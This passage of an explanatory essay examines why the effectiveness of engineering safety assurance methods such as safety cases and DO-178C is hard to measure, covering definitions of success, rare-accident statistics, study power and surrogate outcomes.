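# Why the effectiveness of safety assurance methods is so hard to measure

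## What safety assurance methods are and how they are supposed to prevent accidents

Safety assurance is the branch of engineering that aims to show that a dangerous system, such as a nuclear reactor, an oil platform or the software that flies an airliner, is safe enough to use. An assurance method is any activity meant to give justified confidence that a system is safe. These methods include standards for developers to follow, hazard analyses (systematic searches for the ways a system could hurt someone), reviews by engineers from outside the project, and safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. "Assurance case" is a broader term for arguments that may also cover security or other properties.

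The boundaries between these activities are unclear. A designer uses a bench test to find out whether a brake holds, and the same test gives a regulator a reason to trust the brake. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, raises a similar difficulty about simulations of hazardous situations, which one engineer might count as part of the safety case and another as an input to it. Anyone who wants to measure what a safety case adds has to decide what counts as part of it.

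The oldest methods came from investigating accidents. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, uses steam boilers to trace their history. Nineteenth-century engineers investigated explosions, worked out the causes and adopted practices such as drilling rivet holes instead of punching them. In Britain, 561 boilers exploded between 1866 and 1875, killing 636 people. Between 1886 and 1895, there were 317 explosions and 185 deaths, although boilers by then ran at much higher pressures. Rules based on past failures offer far less protection against new kinds of failure, which became the bigger worry as machines grew more complicated.

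### Prescriptive and goal-based standards

A prescriptive standard lists the activities a developer must carry out or the evidence it must produce. A goal-based standard sets the safety goal and leaves the developer to argue that the system meets it.

DO-178C, the document that governs most software on civil aircraft, is an example of a prescriptive method. RTCA, an American body whose volunteer committees write guidelines for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issued it in December 2011. Each piece of software gets a level according to the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft. Level A has the most rigorous objectives and Level E has none (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate ’78*). Rushby counts 71 objectives for the most critical software. The previous version, DO-178B, had 66 at Level A, 65 at Level B, 57 at Level C and 28 at Level D. One objective is that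 the software's high-level requirements should be verifiable. For some objectives, people independent of the development team have to do the checking.

The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the circular that recognises DO-178C, describes DO-178C as an acceptable way to show compliance with the airworthiness rules but not the only one. A developer may use a different technique but must supply a rationale for it. Rushby points out that this is awkward because DO-178C contains no explicit rationale for its own methods. Holloway and Graydon, both at NASA, set out to reconstruct the missing argument in a 191-page report that also covers a companion document on software tools.

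DO-178C is prescriptive only in the sense that it fixes the list of things the developer must show at the end. The developer can choose the programming language, the design and the way of working. Rushby writes that standards generally specify only the evidence and don't state the claim or the argument, which remain implicit in the committee's deliberations.

For much of its heavy industry, Britain instead adopted the approach that a government committee under Lord Robens recommended in 1972. The committee argued that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals rather than dictate methods. Offshore oil and gas kept its older permit system until 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, recommended safety cases, and the first offshore safety case regulations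 followed in 1992.

Their current successor is *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. These regulations require the operator of a platform to demonstrate, among other things, that its management system is adequate, that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, and that it has evaluated the risks and has taken, or will take, suitable measures to control them. The operator has to argue which measures are suitable. British law requires it to reduce risk as far as is "reasonably practicable", which means until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

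Goal-based and prescriptive standards mix in practice. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of six British industries, notes that the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, recommends starting from accepted industry practice when judging what is reasonably practicable. An operator's argument under a goal-based regime may therefore well rest on compliance with a prescriptive code, so studies that compare "safety cases" with "standards" are seldom comparing two fully separate methods.

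### Inside a safety case

A safety case has three elements. The claim states the property that the developer wants to establish, the evidence is the collection of test results, analyses and records, and the argument explains why this evidence is enough to support this claim. A toy version for the wheel brakes of an airliner might run:

- Claim: the brakes are acceptably safe for landings within the aircraft's weight and runway limits.
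- Argument: the brakes can cause an accident either by failing to act when the pilot calls for them or by acting when nobody has, and the design makes both acceptably unlikely.
- Evidence: a hazard analysis that found these two dangers, tests at maximum landing weight, and a study of what happens when each valve, sensor or computer fails.

An aircraft engineer would immediately object that brakes get very hot in a heavy landing and can catch fire, and nothing in the three lines deals with that. The argument wrongly assumes that the hazard analysis found every credible danger. Proponents of safety cases would say that this gap was already in the engineers' thinking, and that the point of writing the argument down is to let someone see it.

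Real safety cases are much larger. The top claim breaks down into subclaims, which break down further until each one rests directly on evidence. Sujan and colleagues report that safety cases in the petrochemical industry often run to several hundred pages. The reasoning is almost always inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim likely without proving it, because no one can test every path through a large program or foresee every circumstance in which a platform will operate.

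Many engineers use a definition from the UK Ministry of Defence, which requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Holloway and Graydon object that these adjectives build success into the definition. A bad safety case would then not count as a safety case, so no study could find one that failed. The definition at the start of this section therefore leaves the adjectives out.

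### Two routes to fewer accidents

If safety cases and other assurance methods reduce harm, they do so by changing how people act, which could happen in two main ways.

Along the design route, the people who build the case learn something and change the system or the way they operate it. As a chain, it looks like this:

method → better understanding → changed design → fewer hazards → fewer accidents

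In the brake example, the engineers notice the missing fire hazard while writing the argument, so they add temperature sensors and a minimum cooling time before the next take-off. A brake fire becomes less likely, and over many years of flying fewer aircraft burn. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) argues that the central role of a safety case should be to drive design and operation, which it cannot do if it is written after the design is finished. The offshore regulations also allow for this by requiring the operator of a planned production platform to send the regulator a design notification early enough for the design to take account of anything the regulator raises within three months.

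Habli and colleagues sketch such a chain for aircraft software, using wheel braking as one of two examples. It starts with a choice of method: a structured safety case, a hazard log (a detailed table of dangers and their risk ratings) or the paperwork of DO-178C. The intermediate result is a better understanding and control of how software failures contribute to hazards, which researchers could gauge through interviews, surveys and observation. The final result is a drop in safety events caused by software over five years of operation. They suggest that the strength of the chain depends on the system. A clearer and more rigorous argument might make almost no difference for conventional brake software in a piloted airliner, but might prevent accidents when software taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. They offer both suggestions as hypotheses to test.

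Any link in the chain can fail. Engineers may learn nothing new, or learn something only after the design is frozen. A change may remove one hazard and introduce another, or remove a hazard that would never have caused an accident. The diagram also leaves out the safety work that a method may displace. As Habli and colleagues note, the money for a safety case is likely to come from some other safety activity, so a method could improve understanding a little and still leave the system less safe than if the same engineers had spent their time on more testing.

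In the approval route, someone with authority reads the safety case, finds it inadequate and keeps the system out of use, even if the design doesn't change. That person may be a manager inside the company, but the clearest examples are legal. Under the 2015 Regulations, the operator of a production platform must normally submit its safety case at least six months before starting up, and may not start until the regulator has accepted it. If the regulator considers the proposed measures against a major accident insufficient and notifies the operator, the platform must not run. The regulator can also direct an operator to revise an accepted case and, if the revision is inadequate, suspend the case, which shuts the platform down. Under the assessment procedure of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), staff can return a submission after an initial review if it has little prospect of acceptance.

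This route depends more on the regulator who reads the case than on whoever writes it. The regulator needs enough skilled people to tell a weak case from a strong one, and must be willing to reject a weak one. Sujan and colleagues found that many of the industries they reviewed had poorly defined acceptance criteria, and warn that this can strain regulators who are already short of staff.

The routes can help each other, because an operator who expects a hard review has a reason to fix problems beforehand. They can also conflict, because a team whose main aim is to get a document accepted has more reason to collect favourable evidence than to look for problems. Lord Cullen seems to have seen this danger. Sujan and colleagues report his view that the safety case should primarily assure the operators themselves that they have been systematic and thorough, and that satisfying the regulator should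 come second.

Both routes failed for the RAF Nimrod, a military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the accident, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. Preparing it did not lead anyone to correct those dangers, and the finished case did not lead anyone to ground the aircraft. Haddon-Cave concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have saved the aircraft. Hawkins takes this as evidence that safety cases are crucial, provided that people use them well. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because it rests on one investigator's judgement of what would have happened to one aircraft.

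### Four research terms

Judgements of that kind are the raw material of the whole subject, and researchers have names for the parts.

A *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same project or system without the safety assurance method. For example, according to Rushby, reportable accidents in the UK offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the change to safety cases. The counterfactual is the number of accidents the industry would have had in those years without safety cases.

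A *confounder* is a factor that affects both who adopts a method and how safe they are, so its effect on safety can be mistaken for the method's effect. For example, Britain introduced railway safety cases in 1994 as part of privatising its railways, so any effect of privatisation on accidents could look like an effect of safety cases.

*Exposure* is the amount of operation over which someone counts accidents. A railway that doubles its traffic will probably have more accidents even if it is no more dangerous, so analysts divide the number of train accidents by the distance trains have travelled.

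A *surrogate outcome* is something researchers count in place of accidents because it is easier to count. For example, major accidents at chemical plants are so rare that an inspector might count small leaks instead, hoping that plants with more leaks are also more likely to explode.

### Long use and little evidence

Britain has required safety cases for nuclear installations since 1965, for offshore platforms since 1992, for railways since 1994 and for defence equipment since about 1996. Sujan and colleagues, including Tim Kelly, who did much of the early work on how to structure safety arguments, found that industries had adopted safety cases on face validity, because it seemed obviously better to state the reasoning about safety openly than to leave it implicit. Habli and colleagues, at the University of York, where a good part of the method was developed, call the evidence for the value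 of safety cases weak. Civil aircraft have extremely low accident rates, and their makers can certify them without a safety case. This doesn't settle the matter in favour of prescriptive standards, because Rushby, who regards existing aviation practices as plainly effective, concedes that "we do not really know why". The effectiveness of these methods is hard to measure because people disagree over what "working" means, accidents are rare, comparison projects are lacking, adopters select themselves, documents are confidential, and quality scores differ from one assessor to the next.

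## What it would mean for an assurance method to work

Before anyone can test whether a software safety standard works, they have to decide what counts as working, and the standards do little to define it. ISO 26262, a safety standard for electronics in cars, offers requirements and processes to "help avoid" the risks of electrical and electronic failures. If following it prevented only one failure in a thousand, it would still have helped. Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that this wording gives no way to check whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They add that it may be unfair to expect that from a document that a whole industry had to agree on.

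In May 2014, Graydon and Holloway, the two NASA researchers who reconstructed the missing argument behind DO-178C, held a workshop on how to assess standards for safety-critical software. It brought together researchers, companies and regulators, and was the first on the subject as far as they know. In their view, relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is an experiment, and one that is unlikely to settle anything if nobody has planned what data to collect. The workshop produced four definitions of "working", and Graydon and Holloway concluded that the field has not agreed on any of them.

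### Four definitions

On the most demanding definition, a standard works if following it reduces uncertainty about how the software will behave and puts a limit on the uncertainty that remains. Compliance can make it more likely that someone spots a dangerous mistake before the system enters service, though it can't prove that a program is safe. Graydon and Holloway describe the requirements of a standard as a series of filters, each of which may catch faults that the others miss. To test whether a standard meets this definition, researchers would have to estimate how many dangerous faults get through all the filters and check whether the number is as low as the certifier believed.

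To see why that is difficult, suppose a program starts with 100 dangerous faults and the standard requires three checks, each of which catches 80% of them. If the checks miss faults independently of one another, an average of 0.8 faults survive (100 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three miss the same faults, 20 survive. Researchers could know each check's catch rate exactly and still not know which case they were in. Graydon and Holloway consider this definition the most relevant to deciding whether to put a system into service, but they think too little is known to say whether any standard meets it.

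A more modest definition is that a standard works if developers make fewer of certain known mistakes, or catch more of them. Researchers would list the mistakes from research and past accidents, then count how often each one appears in software built with and without the standard. This is easier to measure, but a standard can meet the definition and still leave a new kind of system dangerous. Graydon and Holloway give the example of a rule that bans most backward jumps in assembly language, the low-level code closest to the machine's own instructions. The rule may have reduced errors in the order in which programs run their steps, but it doesn't apply to most modern languages. A team using a newer language could follow many such rules and avoid every listed mistake, but still make mistakes that nobody had thought to list.

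A standard might also work by making developers more competent. Engineers who read it may look up the techniques it recommends and develop good habits, which would improve their systems even if nobody checked for compliance. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing what engineers know and do before and after they work under the standard. Alternatively, the standard may be so hard to meet that it keeps incompetent firms out of the market. To detect that, researchers would need to find out which firms gave up or never entered.

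Several people at the workshop thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without their standards. If they are right, a trial that gave a standard to half of a group of excellent teams would find no reduction in faults. The standard would seem useless even if it protected the public from bad firms, because those firms would not be in the trial.

Under the remaining definition, a standard works if it gives certifiers a way to block unsafe systems or insist on safer ones. Developers do better work because a certifier might reject their system, and a certifier can withhold approval until they adopt a safer design or better tools. The standard could work even if its text were vague and its checks had many gaps, as long as certifiers could tell a safe system from an unsafe one. The same text might achieve nothing in an industry where companies assess themselves.

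Researchers could count the refusals assessors issued and the design changes they obtained, then check whether those changes made the systems safer. But a low count would be hard to interpret, because assessors who never refuse anyone may be lax, or so strict that nobody dares to submit poor work.

### Correct software and safe systems

Software is correct if it does what its specification requires, whereas a system is safe if it is acceptably unlikely to hurt anyone. If the specification for an airliner's brakes leaves out the danger of fire after a heavy landing, the programmers can implement it perfectly and the brakes can still catch fire.

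DO-178C is mainly about correctness. Its objectives concern whether the software meets its requirements, which come from a separate safety analysis of the whole aircraft system. Engineers may carry out that analysis under another document, ARP4754A. Graydon and Holloway suggest that one reason for such divisions is to spare programmers from having to be safety experts. In Rushby's (2016) summary of the record, errors in implementing software had caused no aircraft incidents, but faults in the requirements had caused several. On that record, DO-178C seems to work when judged on correctness, while the larger process of making aircraft software safe has sometimes failed. Researchers who counted every software-related incident against DO-178C would be including failures in work that its committee left to others. Graydon and Holloway therefore suggest that studying how combinations of standards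 affect safety may be useful.

Some dangers come from design choices that a test of correctness would miss. A designer might save money by putting a function into an unrelated avionics unit with spare processing power. If the unit then fails, the crew may struggle to see how the error messages relate to what the aircraft is doing. A car radio that gets louder as the car speeds up needs a data link to the engine's controller, and an attacker might use that link to reach the lights or brakes. If a manufacturer decides to fit electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control in a skid, ISO 26262 applies to the system's design. Graydon and Holloway note that the decision whether to fit it might matter more for safety.

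Suppose a study shows that software built to one standard has fewer dangerous faults than software built to another, but takes twice as much work to build. A regulator choosing between the standards needs to know how many fewer. Many experiments can show which of two methods did better without giving a reliable estimate of the gap, and Graydon and Holloway warn that such a result would not be enough for a decision about cost-effectiveness. Even a good estimate wouldn't settle the choice, because how much to pay for extra safety is a political question.

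### Text, practice or recipe

Researchers also have to choose whether to evaluate the text of a standard, the way companies apply it, or the set of techniques a team uses to comply, which Graydon and Holloway call a "recipe".

The text is by far the easiest to study. It is the same for everyone, it contains no company secrets, and one person can analyse it at a desk. A careful reader can find ambiguous requirements, gaps in the implied argument, and known types of error that no requirement addresses. But the reader can't learn from the text what engineers do when they follow it. One British defence standard covers everything from soldiers' personal equipment to aircraft carriers, so two compliant projects may have very little in common. Safety researchers study the gap between rules and practice as a subject in its own right. *Understanding Safety Engineering Practice* (Osborne, Hawkins and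 Alexander, 2024) compares practice as people want it, as the rules require it and as observers find it. It suggests that many attempts to improve safety engineering have achieved little because they did not address the real obstacles to good work.

To study a standard as companies apply it, researchers would examine bug, incident and accident reports from real projects. These records reflect all of the standard's effects on the product, including those nobody predicted, but they also reflect many other factors. Graydon and Holloway mention that even the developers' office layout might affect the number of defects. Companies interpret the same requirement differently, which makes the data noisy, and old records may describe methods that developers have since abandoned. Companies may also refuse to release their records.

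A recipe is more specific. One of Graydon and Holloway's examples combines four ingredients:

- reviews to check that the requirements are correct
- code written in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language that lets engineers prove properties of a program
- an operating system that gives each part of the software a fixed share of time
- MC/DC testing, in which testers show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

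Findings about a recipe apply, to some degree, wherever a team uses it, including on projects under a goal-based standard. But researchers who study only the techniques can easily misjudge the effect of certification. Suppose engineers work more carefully because they know an outside certifier will audit them. Researchers studying certified projects would attribute the benefit of the audit to the recipe, and a company that used the same recipe but checked its own work would get worse results than it expected from the study. Studies of recipes are therefore a poor way to find out whether standards work mainly by giving power to certifiers.

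### Seven claims about safety cases

Safety cases are harder to pin down than standards such as DO-178C, because their supporters credit them with so many different benefits. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), in *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*, a report for NASA, collected these benefits and reduced them to seven claims about assurance cases, the wider category. In paraphrase:

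1. Assurance cases succeed where they are suitable.
2. They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
3. They allocate responsibility better than earlier practice did.
4. They organise information more effectively than conventional methods.
5. They address the challenges of certifying modern systems.
6. They are an efficient route to certification compared with other approaches.
7. They are a practical and robust way to establish due diligence, that is, to show that a developer has taken proper care.

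Habli and colleagues call the list a valuable step but consider the claims too broad to study easily. The claim about suitability is close to circular, because a supporter can explain any failure by deciding afterwards that the project was unsuitable. "More comprehensive" could mean that the engineers found more hazards or wrote more pages. A company could establish due diligence, and so protect itself in court, without making its product any safer. The claim about organising information is the closest to testable. Researchers could time people as they look for a fact in two sets of documents, but they would still have to choose the people and the fact.

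None of the seven claims is about accidents, so all of them could be true of a method that had never prevented one. The evidence for them is also limited. According to Habli and colleagues, Rinehart and colleagues relied on interviews in which people reported their own experience, and on a literature with very little systematic empirical work.

### A template for testable claims

Graydon (2020), in *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, broke the broad claims down into smaller ones with a common form:

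*[A form of argument] produces more or better [kind of value] for [an actor] than [an alternative].*

An older dispute about formal logic shows how the template works. Some computer scientists want engineers to write safety arguments in mathematical symbols so that a computer can check the reasoning. An engineer would then replace an English sentence about when an aircraft's thrust reversers can operate with a line of symbols such as ¬on_ground ⇒ ¬reversers_enabled, which means that if the aircraft is not on the ground, the reversers are not enabled. Filled in for this proposal, the template might read:

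*An argument written in formal logic helps certifiers find more errors of reasoning than the same argument written in ordinary English.*

Researchers could test that by putting the same errors into both versions, giving each version to a different group of certifiers and counting how many errors each group finds. The result might be different for a manager who has to decide whether to change an operating procedure, because the manager may be unable to read the symbols at all. Graydon's earlier survey, *Formal Assurance Arguments*, found 20 papers that proposed or discussed some kind of formal argument. Few made an explicit claim about its benefits, and none of those backed the claim with substantial evidence.

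The choice of value matters as much as the choice of actor. Graydon observes that most safety arguments infer that engineers have dealt with every hazard because they searched adequately and dealt with every hazard they found. A hazard that the search missed would make the conclusion false. An engineer can make the logic valid by changing the first premise to "the engineers found every hazard", but that only moves the doubt into the premise. The revised argument for the airliner's brakes would pass a computer check of its logic, and the fire hazard would still be missing. Formal logic might therefore do well in an experiment that counted reasoning errors but make no difference in one that counted overlooked hazards.

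Even if one version clearly won, there would be some doubt about whether it would also do better on real projects, where certifiers have deadlines and colleagues who may not want to hear about a flaw. Alexander (2023), in *Exemplar Papers for Reality-Based Safety Engineering*, distinguishes validation, which shows how well a method is likely to work in practice, from evaluation, which shows how well it actually works in practice. An experiment with planted errors is validation.

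Habli and colleagues object that the template generates many small claims that don't obviously fit together and, more seriously, that it leaves out the type of system and the context in which people develop it. They list factors that could change the answer, including how novel and complex the system is, how independent the safety engineers are from the developers, and how prescriptive the regulations are. They guess that clearer arguments matter more for a self-taxiing aircraft than for conventional brake software, but the template has no place for that guess. They also suggest that too much formality could backfire on the taxiing system by making it harder for people to communicate and by hiding doubts that are difficult to express in symbols.

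Graydon and Holloway saw a similar problem with DO-178C, whose levels reflect the danger to the aircraft and the people aboard. If an aircraft has nobody aboard, losing it may matter much less than hitting another aircraft, so a standard that works well for airliners could be a poor use of money for drones.

The obvious fix is to add two more blanks to the template, one for the system and one for the setting. Each claim would then be more accurate, but it would apply to fewer projects, and researchers would need many more studies to cover an industry. They would also struggle to compare methods on the same system in the same setting because, as Habli and colleagues point out, senior managers are unlikely to pay for assuring the same system twice. Differences between industries also make results harder to combine. *Ethical Assurance* (2021), a proposal to use similar arguments for the ethics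 of data-driven technologies, cites the wide variation in how industries develop safety cases as one reason the evidence for them remains inconclusive.

### What a safety case is for

The "kind of value" may be the hardest blank to fill, because safety engineers disagree about what a safety case is for. Graydon published two papers on this disagreement in 2017, one on the "many conflicting visions" of the safety case and one on the "schools of thought" in safety argumentation. Habli and colleagues took up the idea and asked whether the schools' goals are compatible. Engineers from different schools could agree on every fact about a safety case and still disagree about whether it had worked.

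The main purpose of some assurance methods is to help someone judge whether a system is safe enough. For example, British military contractors must produce a safety case that demonstrates that the system is safe so far as is reasonably practicable. The natural test of safety cases is whether people who read them make better decisions about which systems to allow.

The same contractors must also maintain the case throughout the contract, add data from the system's use that may support or undermine the argument, and record the safety committee's key decisions. Here the case is a working record, and Graydon lists operators who change procedures and developers who modify existing systems among the people who need it. A good test might be whether an engineer who wants to replace a valve can find out which safety assumptions depend on it. *Safety Case Development*, a study of industrial practice,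 found that much of this knowledge was often known to a few key people but missing from the document. Such a case could satisfy a regulator who can question those people but be nearly useless once they have retired.

It is also possible that most of the benefit comes from writing the case. In a talk about whether AI would produce better assurance cases, Bloomfield (2025) distinguished people who produce a good case because they struggled with it from people who produce one despite struggling. A tool that writes the case for engineers saves money if the struggle is only a nuisance, but if the struggle is what makes them understand their system, the tool takes away that benefit, however good the document looks. Habli and colleagues similarly suggest that manual work, which researchers often present as a weakness of safety cases, may be what gets engineers to think. A safety case that nobody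 read could then still be a success if writing it had led the engineers to fix something.

These purposes can conflict. A contractor who wants quick approval has a reason to keep the case short and confident, while the engineer who later takes over the system needs to see the doubts and the rejected options. If an experiment found that regulators approved shorter cases faster and made no more mistakes, the contractor would conclude that shorter cases worked better, but the engineer would have good reason to disagree.

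## Why accident counts are too small to show a difference

The most direct way to test an assurance method would be to compare accident counts in systems that used it and similar systems that didn't, but for most dangerous technology the counts are too small to show a difference. A common requirement for civil aircraft is that a critical system should fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours of flight. Regulators have good reason to ask for such a low rate. As Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. However, nobody can confirm a rate that low by testing.

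### One system that never fails

Suppose a system fails at random, at an average rate of λ failures per hour that doesn't change over time. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). Engineers who have seen no failures in T hours can ask how high the rate could be before such a clean run became implausible. The usual cut-off is a 5% chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/T, or about 3/T

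After a system runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about three per 1,000 hours. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than one per billion hours, they would have to watch the system run without a failure for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached a similar conclusion about testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average of one failure every 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system, and one failure would give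 a very poor estimate of the rate anyway.

Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and use the trend to predict how reliable the program will become. They tested this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

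The other shortcut is to test faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and testers can try ten a second, the expected test time falls to about 16 months. But a flight control system already handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is little idle time to skip. Computers have become much faster since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that engineers can now simulate very long tests. They argue that the main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers can be trusted.

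In their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini asked what a reasonable observer should believe after a clean run. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees T hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is:

T/(T + t)

When t equals T, this probability is one half, so a billion hours without a failure justify no more than an even chance of another billion. An observer who starts with a strong belief in the system can be more confident, but the extra confidence comes mostly from that starting belief. In one of their examples, the observer can test the system for only a thousand hours and wants an even chance that it will last a million. To reach that conclusion, the observer has to believe in the million hours more or less from the start.

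That belief would usually come from the way the developers built the system, so Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much confidence a development method's record justifies. If a method has succeeded on all of n projects, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, and reaching 99% takes 98 out of 98. A project counts as a success only if the product really was as reliable as required, which testers can't establish until the product has been used a great deal. The formula also assumes that the projects are alike, and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

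IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, mostly regulates how developers work rather than the finished software. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a chapter about the standard, attributes this partly to the weakness of statistical testing. The chapter adds that no one has reliably demonstrated a causal link between those working methods and the quality of the product.

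The problem is much smaller where the target is modest. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule above, 30,000 realistic trials without a failure would support that figure. A plant can then get the rest of its protection from separate equipment. Littlewood and Strigini complain that other engineers have misread their work as setting one numerical limit for all software. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do. They also found that requirements were getting harder to check. The emergency shutdown system for Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, was allowed to fail at most once in 10 million demands, and the proposed design for a newer plant set the limit at once in a billion.

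### Two groups of systems

A study that compares two methods only has to show that one group has fewer accidents than the other, not that any system meets a target, but this still takes a lot of accidents. Suppose 250 offshore installations have safety cases and 250 similar ones don't. Suppose also that an installation without a safety case has a major accident once in 1,000 years on average, and that safety cases halve this rate.

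Researchers usually design a study so that it has only a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance (its "power") of finding the difference they are looking for. If A is the number of accidents without safety cases and B the number with them, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Researchers compare the counts on a logarithmic scale, where a halving has a size of ln 2, or 0.693.
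2. The random error in that comparison has a standard deviation of roughly √(1/A + 1/B).
3. For 5% significance and 80% power, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times as large as this error. The error can therefore be no more than 0.693/2.80, or 0.2475.
4. If B is half of A, then 1/A + 1/B = 3/A. Setting 3/A equal to 0.2475² gives A = 49, and B is about 25.

Together, the 250 installations without safety cases have one accident every four years, so the study would have to run for 196 years to record its 49 accidents.

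The same calculation for other effects gives:

| True reduction in accidents | Accidents needed without the method | Accidents needed with it | Length of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 5 | about 80 years |
| 50% | 49 | 25 | about 200 years |
| 25% | 221 | 166 | about 890 years |
| 10% | 1,493 | 1,343 | about 6,000 years |

The formula is only approximate when the counts are as low as five, but no study of this kind could detect a 10% reduction in major accidents. A reduction of that size might easily justify the cost of a method.

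If safety cases halved the accident rate, we would expect five accidents in the group without them and two or three in the group with them over a 20-year study of the same 500 installations. The study would have less than a 15% chance of detecting that difference, and there is a 23% chance that the group with safety cases would have at least as many accidents as the group without. A finding of "no significant difference" would therefore be almost no evidence that safety cases don't work. A dramatic difference would also be suspect, because with so few accidents, one or two more or fewer can change the result.

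Counting deaths instead of accidents wouldn't help. The 167 deaths on Piper Alpha came from one event with one set of causes, so a researcher who treated them as independent observations would be far too confident in the result. Copies of the same software raise a similar problem. A thousand airliners of one type quickly build up flying hours, but they all run the same program, so those hours show only how reliable that program is. Comparing two software standards requires many different programs.

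Researchers could shorten the study to about 20 years by increasing each group to 2,500 installations. But there may not be 5,000 installations similar enough to compare, and the method, the technology and the regulator could change in that time.

### Near misses and defects

The usual reply is to count something more common. If there are 100 near misses for every major accident, the 196-year study takes about two years. But a surrogate outcome of this kind can stand in for accidents only under two conditions, which a pair of equations makes clear:

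recorded near misses = real near misses × share that people report

accidents = real near misses × share that turn into accidents

If a method changes neither the share of near misses that staff report nor the share that become accidents, recorded near misses and accidents fall by the same proportion. But a method can easily change both shares. Suppose it cuts real near misses on a group of platforms from 200 a year to 100, while the share that staff report rises from 40% to 80%, perhaps because the method came with a better safety culture. The platforms record 80 near misses a year both before and after, so the records don't show the improvement. If only reporting had improved, recorded near misses would have doubled to 160, and the method would seem to have made the platforms more dangerous.

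Leak counts can also mislead because the share of leaks that lead to explosions can change. An operator might add fire walls and better gas detectors, so that a leak is less likely to end in an explosion. Accidents would then fall while the number of leaks stayed the same. Another operator might stop hundreds of small leaks that could never have ignited, which would lower the leak count without preventing any explosions. Researchers could test whether leaks are a good surrogate by checking whether methods that reduce leaks also reduce explosions, but there are too few explosions for that.

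Counts of software defects have the same weakness, because some faults cause errors far more often than others. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A standard that removed all of those faults would cut the defect count by about a third but make almost no difference to anyone using a single copy. On a fleet of 1,000 machines running continuously, though, each of those faults would cause an error about once every five years. The benefit of a lower defect count therefore depends on which faults were removed and how widely the software is used.

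Faults that cause frequent failures also tend to be found first, so later fixes improve reliability less. In another of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a military-style command and control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold.

Data on driverless cars show most clearly why reporting matters. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared human drivers with the driverless cars of Waymo, a robotaxi company. The study covered July 2021 to December 2024, when American rules required companies to report almost any physical contact involving a driverless car, but human drivers often don't report even crashes that injure someone.

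The researchers read descriptions of 736 incidents involving highly automated vehicles from several companies and judged 78% of them too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to the police. In the raw data, Waymo cars with no human driver had 372 incidents in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. On these figures, Waymo's cars crashed about 80% more often than people did. After the researchers removed the minor incidents, 64 crashes were left, and Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate.

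The researchers' judgements about what a reasonable person would report are subjective, and the descriptions often lacked detail. To be cautious, they kept every "maybe" in Waymo's count. Researchers who study near misses in other industries rarely have even this much information, because nobody writes up the near misses that staff chose not to report.

### The argument from fault-free software

If so little can be learned from failures, it is hard to see what good reason a certifier could have to approve an airliner. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) offer an explanation in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*. The final checks on critical software are not supposed to find faults, and if they did, the certifier would lose confidence in the whole development process. Rushby and his colleagues conclude that nobody can evaluate a standard by measuring reductions in faults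 or failures. They suggest that the extra checking is meant to make people more confident that the software has no dangerous faults.

Let p be the probability that the software is free of such faults. If it is, it never fails. If it isn't, suppose that it fails with probability q on each flight. The chance that it gets through n flights without failing is:

P(no failure in n flights) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

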